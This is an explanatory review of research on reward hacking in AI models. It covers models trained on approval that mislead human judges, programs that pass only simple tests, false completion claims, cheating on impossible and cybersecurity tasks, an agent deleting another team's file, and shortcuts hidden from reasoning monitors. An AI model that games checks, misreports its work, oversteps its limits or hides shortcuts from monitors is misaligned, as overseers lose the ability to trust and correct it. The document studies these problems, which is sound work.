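| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved. The share of wrong reading answers that judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points with the first reward, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. After training with the first reward, their verdicts on reading answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

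The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from errors moving to harder questions. The model's wrong answers to the same questions had become harder to judge.

The judges worked at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. Most judges made more mistakes after the training, but with only ten people judging programs, that result was barely statistically significant.

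Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models for correctness. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. This suggests that the approval-based rewards caused most of the earlier increase, and that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make errors more convincing.

After training, the model's arguments in the reading task were more consistent and their false evidence was more plausible. Before training, the model sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through an argument, and judges noticed. In one case after training, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, which the judge cited as a reason to agree.

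### Passing the two simplest tests

The programming task shows how this can happen without any persuasive writing. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, judges wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, defined as those that the untrained model's programs passed most often. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. The correlation between correctness and human verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

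An invented problem shows what such a reward misses. The task is to find the smallest number of coins that add up to a given amount, with an unlimited supply of each coin. This program keeps taking the largest coin that fits:

```python
def fewest_coins(coins, amount):
    count = 0
    for coin in sorted(coins, reverse=True):
        while amount >= coin:
            amount -= coin
            count += 1
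    return count
```

| Input | Coins | Amount | Program's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1, 5, 10 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Simple | 1, 2, 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Unusual | 1, 3, 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Large | 1, 5, 10 | 1,000,000,000 | Probably too slow to finish in time | 100,000,000 |

The program passes both simple tests. On the unusual input, it uses three coins (4 + 1 + 1), although two (3 + 3) would be enough. On the large input, it subtracts 10 a hundred million times instead of dividing once.

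Taking the largest coin is a shortcut that gives the right answer for most everyday sets of coins, which are also the ones a busy judge is likely to try. A judge could easily see the mistake by trying coins worth 1, 3 and 4, but one who has ten minutes and doesn't think of that input will accept the program. The program is therefore unverifiable for that judge, although the judge could have checked the input that would expose it.

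This program gets the same reward as a correct one. Training may even favour the shortcut, because a correct method is more complicated and a small mistake in it could make one of the simple tests fail.

Judges can also start to accept more wrong programs without any program getting worse. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 35 are correct, 20 are wrong but pass the simple tests, and 45 fail the simple tests. Training then gets 20 of those 45 to pass the simple tests, but they still fail other tests. A judge who relies on the simple tests now accepts 40 of the 65 wrong programs (62%) instead of 20 (31%). This is another example of the correction problem, in which the model improves only on what the judge checks.

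The real programs don't all fit this description. In one pair that Wen and colleagues show, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote. In another pair, the trained model's program did better on the full set as well, passing 26.8% compared with zero. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of a judge's three to five tests, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first.

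Judges also look for familiar mistakes in the code. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk can give change to everybody in a queue. The untrained model's program looked up the previous two customers without checking that they existed, and the judge quickly spotted this. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed five tests the judge wrote.

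The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so judges had to rely more on tests. The reward did not measure readability, so this change needs another explanation.

A classifier that reads the model's internal activity might catch errors that judges miss, but the one Wen and colleagues tried did little better than chance. The same kind of classifier had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code.

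### A reward model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and at first got a similar result, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so they inspected the original code and found two serious problems.

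The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument from the model being trained, but not the story, so it couldn't check quotations or reliably reward the answer the story supported. The model being trained received only the beginning of the story, cut to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) from a typical length of about 5,000. A check with GPT-4o found that in roughly 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer, but it could still increase its reward by arguing more convincingly.

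Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both models. This required Llama 3.1, a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also had it reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With all these changes, accuracy now rose along with the reward during training, from 49%, about what guessing would achieve, to 72%.

To separate the effect of the story from the other changes, they hid the story again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the improvement depended on access to the story. But accuracy didn't fall as it had in the original set-up, so either the older model or the original instructions must also have contributed to that fall.

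Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy, so they conclude that it was already absent in this version. Their definition excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same, which is close to what the original study reported. Human judges would have to read the new arguments to find out whether this happened, and the re-examination didn't repeat the human study.

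It also didn't rerun the experiment with the other reading reward or the programming task. For programming, Chandna and colleagues made only small checks, which showed that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that programs couldn't exceed 384 tokens. The length limit may have encouraged dense code, which could help explain why the programs became harder to read. Still, the researchers say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the programming result.

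A longer version of the re-examination includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately made the reward flawed to represent flawed human supervision, but never told the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the story because real judges don't have time to check a long text against every answer. They also say that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid it.

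The reply is right that a flawed reward can produce deception without anyone intending it, but it is less convincing when it defends the reading task as realistic. The people in the study had three minutes and the story, so they could look up a suspicious quotation, but the reward model wasn't given the story and couldn't look anything up. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but the main text describes the method as standard RLHF and doesn't discuss the omission.

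The reading results are weak evidence about RLHF in general because they mainly concern training with a reward that can't detect errors, for a model that usually lacks the information to avoid them. The programming result is stronger evidence because its reward did detect some errors and the lack of information was less severe. Together, the two studies support only the conclusion that training can make errors harder for people to spot when the training signal can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If so, giving the judge more information should reduce the effect.

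### Giving the judge more information

In *RLHS*, researchers varied when a customer rated an AI shopping assistant. The customer, played by a larger language model, couldn't see product features, such as a television's resolution, and had to ask the assistant about them. It rated the assistant either straight after the conversation or after learning whether the product it had bought met its requirements.

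The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest product that had it. Buying nothing scored zero. One assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.71, although its ratings were almost perfect. The same assistant trained on the later ratings scored +0.18.

The researchers then tested two such assistants with 200 people. The first was trained on immediate ratings, and the second by a judge who knew the outcome. The second gave better advice, but people couldn't tell when they received it. Immediately after the conversation, they rated their satisfaction at 3.74 out of 5 with the first and 3.69 with the second. Once they learned what they had bought, those ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Buyers regretted 64% of their purchases with the first assistant and 23% with the second.

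*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what assistants from this project told customers about the cheapest product. After training on immediate satisfaction, one assistant more often claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted. Such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% of cases where the assistant's information showed that the product lacked the feature, and from 20.9% to 84.5% of cases where its information didn't mention the feature. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors in the first group, because the assistant had the information it needed to answer correctly.

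A better judge can also help without any new information about the case. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics, using various language models as judges. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for a model with half a billion parameters and three judges from the same family:

| Size of judge | Correct answers | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
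|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |

The figures compare the start of training with the end, except in the last column, which compares the start with the final third. The weakest judge eventually accepted nearly everything, while the model's accuracy collapsed. With the strongest judge, accuracy held steady, but the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted still tripled.

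Wang also trained models by rewarding correct answers. A larger model gained about five points, which it hadn't done with any judge, but the half-billion-parameter model showed no clear gain. The smaller model's flat accuracy under the strongest judge may therefore reflect its own limits. The collapse under the weakest judge is better evidence that the training signal did harm, because accuracy didn't collapse when Wang rewarded correct answers.

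*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for medical questions, with judges marking answers against a list of criteria. At first, a panel of stronger models rejected about 39% of the criteria that a weak judge newly marked as met, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. A stronger judge made fewer such mistakes but still made some. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its earlier improvement, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

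### Blind spots that attract errors and ones that don't

A judge can have a blind spot that training never exploits. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this using rules that allow or block a software agent's actions. A model had to explain each decision by naming the features of the case that mattered, such as the user's role. A computer could identify these features exactly, so the researchers could track the true quality of the explanations while training the model with a deliberately flawed checker.

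One checker tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. A sufficient list stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added, so the checker couldn't detect padding. In one explanation from late in training, the model named eight features when only three determined the decision. The average score the checker gave reached 0.94, while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with an exact checker raised true quality to 0.87.

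Other flaws had different effects:

- A checker that looked only at whether the model said "allow" or "block" soon gave almost every answer full marks. In 137 of 150 training steps, the model had nothing to learn from, and quality hardly changed.
- A checker that couldn't distinguish between a few related features did no harm. It rarely preferred a worse explanation to a better one, so training still pushed in the right direction.

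The padding recurred when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and settings, but the size of the damage varied. All the models were small and the task was narrow.

A model also has to exploit a judge's blind spot by chance before training can reward it for doing so. In one experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a judge accepted every answer that lacked a box around the final result. A model that gave such an answer only 5 times in 76,800 attempts never learned to exploit this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, describes another experiment with eight deliberately biased judges, in which models learned to exploit six of the biases but did not find the other two.

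These results narrow the argument from approval. An error that the judge can't detect becomes more common if the model sometimes makes it and the judge rates it above the alternatives. Otherwise, training may leave it as rare as before.

### Errors that fool the reward but not people

Errors that a language model or a set of tests can't detect may be obvious to people. In one of Wang's examples, the strongest of the three Qwen judges accepted a solution that correctly worked out the number of drawings for each of three children, then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Most adults would spot that the total should be 41. Training had increased the share of errors that this judge accepted, but that doesn't mean people would accept them too.

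Test suites have similar gaps. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write large programs, such as databases and compilers, and improve them over many attempts using visible tests. The models received no further training during this search. Hidden tests then checked whether each program's features worked together, as the instructions required.

Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. For a database, the gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 points to 9. For a C compiler, it grew by 25 points, and for several other programs it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks feedback, and may not help when the work is too hard for it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to establish reward hacking.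 An honest attempt can also contain a bug that the visible tests miss.

One compiler was clearly a shortcut, because it only looked up the expected outputs of the visible test programs, which the agent had stored in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but discarded it because its visible score was lower. A programmer who opened the chosen file would have seen that it contained stored answers instead of a compiler.

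## What is seen in deployed systems

People who use AI systems for real work also encounter shortcuts, but they rarely have an answer key or a planted cue to help them recognise one. One of the most detailed accounts is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published through Redwood Research in April 2026. He based it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

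Greenblatt found that the models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, especially where nobody could tell at a glance whether the work was complete. They also cheated on very hard tasks without making this clear in their reports. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task.

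In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program to run asynchronously (one part can carry on while another waits) and to let a user interrupt it. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The model added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing of its own. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

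The tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed, although passing tests usually indicate that a change works. A quick trial of the program revealed the problem. When Greenblatt asked whether the program now ran asynchronously, the model answered that it didn't.

Several other failures were just as easy to expose:

- A model built a set of questions that should have taken several steps to answer, but included the result of one step in each question. It displayed a neat sample without comment, then pointed out the flaw as soon as Greenblatt asked if there were any issues.
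- A script for setting up new computers reported errors. The model that ran it said only that the task was done.
- One of several parallel attempts to raise a score had blatantly cheated. A model that merged the attempts didn't flag this until he asked.

Greenblatt also used separate AI reviewers, which helped, but they sometimes accepted misleading write-ups, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Their ratings could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because attempts that involved cheating achieved less but looked better. He estimates that instructions and reviews designed for the particular problem resolved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another.

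He suspects that training had rewarded work for looking good on tasks that graders couldn't check well, much as in the experiments on human approval. He doubts that the models were following a deliberate plan to deceive.

His account fits the weak form of the claim, since he saw most of these failures on tasks that were large, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard for a program to check. But it is one person's experience and gives no counts of how often each kind of task went wrong. His use is also unusual, because he often leaves groups of agents to work alone for long periods on problems near the limit of their ability. He expects far fewer failures when somebody works closely with a model on ordinary code.

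### Whether later models do better

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it. In other words, he expects corrections to work where people can check the results but to carry over poorly to other tasks.

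Eight months later, some measures had improved a great deal. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a result from the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. The model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reported that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when the harm seemed low.

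Evidence from real use was less favourable. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 sessions in which its own staff had used Mythos 5. The recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Greenblatt had described similar failures two months earlier, though the review doesn't show how often they happened in typical sessions.

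OpenAI's models didn't improve steadily either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports seriously objectionable behaviour in about 1 in 400 of OpenAI employees' real coding tasks. That category includes making up research results, but also sending sensitive data to unapproved services, which isn't a shortcut in the sense used here.

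The first part of Greenblatt's forecast still looks plausible for behaviour that developers measure, such as false claims of completion. The evidence bears much less on the second part, because developers can report a rate of dishonest summaries only if they can tell which summaries are dishonest.

### False claims on impossible tasks

Testers can make dishonesty easy to detect by setting a task that nobody can complete. An invented example is a function that must return both 3 and 4 for the same input. An honest model would report the contradiction, while a dishonest one might rewrite the tests so that they pass, or claim to have succeeded. The testers know that the claim is false without reading the code.

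Bowkis and colleagues cite two results from such tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behaviors, so the lower one doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is more honest. Cheating that a model admits would count only toward the first figure, and lying about the outcome without tampering with the tests would count only toward the second.

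Comparisons within each test are more useful. The 29% comes from Apollo Research's pre-release test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports lower rates for two earlier models, 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. But GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions on any of Apollo's other tests for covert behaviour.

Anthropic ran its test with and without an instruction not to cheat. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also appear in *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card.

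| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

All six figures are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per figure. If so, the default rates of 45% and 37.5% differ by only three attempts. The fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is harder to attribute to chance. It also suggests that the model could often recognise and avoid cheating, so confusion about what the task allowed doesn't fully explain its default rate.

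An impossible task can also arise by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that no model could solve it. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model then ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert, so people noticed it without having to evaluate the model's answer.

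### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Most users don't set impossible tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by a security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary ones. Its cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
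| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026) describes one such failure in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Free space is usually a sign that the job was done well, but not if somebody needed the deleted file. The other team would discover this mistake quickly.

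Every model faced the same scenarios, but the highest rate in the table is nearly 80 times the lowest, so how often models cheat must depend on more than how easily people can check the task. The averages don't show whether a given model cheats more in scenarios that are harder to check. A model with a rate of 0.8%, for example, could have cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

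### Shortcuts missing from the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have a second model, called a monitor, read that reasoning for signs of cheating. This monitoring fails when a shortcut affects the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning. OpenAI found such cases when it tested GPT-5.5 on health questions that included a patient's own diagnosis, a cue much like the professor's opinion in the earlier experiments. The model discussed the diagnosis cautiously and didn't openly cite it as evidence, so the monitor reasonably concluded that the model hadn't used it. Across the whole test, however, the model was more likely to choose the patient's diagnosis.

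Training could make this problem worse. If developers penalised every shortcut that the monitor found, a model could avoid the penalty by giving up a shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning. An invented example shows how misleading the second outcome would be:

| In 100 tasks | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model discusses | 40 | 10 |
| Shortcuts it doesn't mention | 10 | 40 |
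| All shortcuts | 50 | 50 |

A monitor that only read the reasoning would record a 75% improvement, although the model took as many shortcuts as before.

In the earlier model of correction, errors that judges miss decline slowly or not at all. Here, penalizing visible shortcuts increases the number of hidden ones. It also makes shortcuts harder to verify, because a judge who could have spotted one by reading the reasoning no longer can, though they may still be able to by examining the finished work or the model's actions.

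The evidence on how well models can control their written reasoning is mixed. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 instructions about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was 50,000 characters long, the model followed them 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

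### Hard to do or hard to check?

Greenblatt saw most failures on tasks that are hard to check, but such tasks are usually also hard to do. If a model oversold its work on 5% of the tasks it finds easy and 30% of those it finds hard (invented numbers), whether or not people could check the result, it would still oversell more often on tasks that are hard to check.

| | Easy to do | Hard to do | Work oversold |
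|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks people can check | 80 | 20 | 10% |
| 100 tasks people can't check | 20 | 80 | 25% |

Overselling is 2.5 times as common on the tasks people can't check, but only because more of them are hard to do.

The weak form is only about where failures occur, so it would still be true in this example. But their cause matters for predicting what happens as models improve. If the cause is difficulty, failures should become rarer once models can do the work, but if training has rewarded work for looking good, more capable models may mainly get better at making their work look good.

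Tasks that are hard to do but easy to check help separate the two. In many cybersecurity tests, for example, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a "flag", a hidden string of characters that takes only a moment to check. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 such tasks and audited each attempt. Without an instruction against cheating, all but one model cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the flag from the test system's files. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating.

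Models therefore cheat often on hard tasks even when anyone can check the final answer, which supports the explanation from difficulty. But the flag is also a cue, since having it usually means that the model broke into the system. A tester who checks only the flag will accept a model that found it online. The models exploited this gap, which a tester can close by reading the record of their actions.

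Task difficulty alone does not easily explain two other findings. Lack of ability explains why a model fails an impossible task, but not why it claims to have succeeded. If difficulty were the main cause of cheating, more capable models should cheat less on a fixed set of tasks, but AISI found no clear trend in either direction across the models it tested. AISI suggests that the details of each model's training matter a great deal. Because developers train their models differently, the lack of a clear trend is only weak evidence against a role for difficulty.

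### Failures that nobody reports

These accounts include only failures that somebody caught, so they omit the cases that matter most to the claim. Suppose users encounter 100 failures they can check and 100 they can't, and they catch and report 90 of the first kind and 20 of the second. Anyone who counts the reports will conclude that failures are more than four times as common where people can check, even though they are equally common in both cases.

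A large collection of complaints may show this effect. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathered 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts and used a language model to classify them. It lists 622 destructive actions but only 45 cases of tampering with tests. This may be because users notice when an agent deletes their files but may never notice that it has edited a test. Agents may also destroy things more often than they tamper with tests. The reports are consistent with both explanations, and nobody has verified the individual reports.

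A second selection problem is that the people who look for failures aren't typical users. Greenblatt chose hard tasks, and evaluators often design scenarios to elicit shortcuts. Their reports probably make failures seem more common than they are in everyday use. The reports may also exaggerate the difference in failure rates between easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks, because someone who works mainly on hard-to-check tasks will find most of their failures there.

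The number of recorded failures also depends on how closely people look. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with an earlier finding by NIST, the US standards agency, of cheating in 0.3% of records from the same family of tasks. The two figures have different denominators. If models passed 41.5% of tasks and cheated in 37.1% of those passes, about 15% of all attempts were passes that involved cheating, still about 50 times the earlier rate. NIST used older records, and the models and test conditions may have differed, so closer auditing probably explains only part of the gap. NIST also warns that its figures cover only what its tool detected and may miss cases.

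Even careful estimates of what a monitor misses can't count cheats that people also fail to recognise. AISI, for example, tested its automated monitor on cheating that people had identified by hand, so the test can only show how many recognisable cheats the monitor overlooks. AISI therefore treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

### What turns up when somebody looks

Many of the failures on record went unnoticed only because nobody had checked. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived people, and 5 in which it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records, so routine monitoring of those existing records could have caught every listed case. However, the list might be missing cases in which an agent did erase the evidence,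 since those would be harder to discover.

Asking the model is even easier, but the evidence conflicts on whether it works. Greenblatt usually got an honest answer as soon as he asked whether the work was complete. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. The different questions may partly explain the different results. Whether a program runs asynchronously has a factual answer, but whether an action was suspicious depends on how the model understood the rules, and models often described their cheating as allowed.

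In AISI's tests, reading the models' reasoning was not enough to catch all cheating. Models often cheated without writing anything about it, though some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch cheating the model writes about, but it also has to examine the model's actions to catch the rest.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but can also change its form. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions lowered the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although they made four models cheat more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. A tester who looked only for web searches would therefore have overestimated the improvement, even though evidence of the probing was still in the records.
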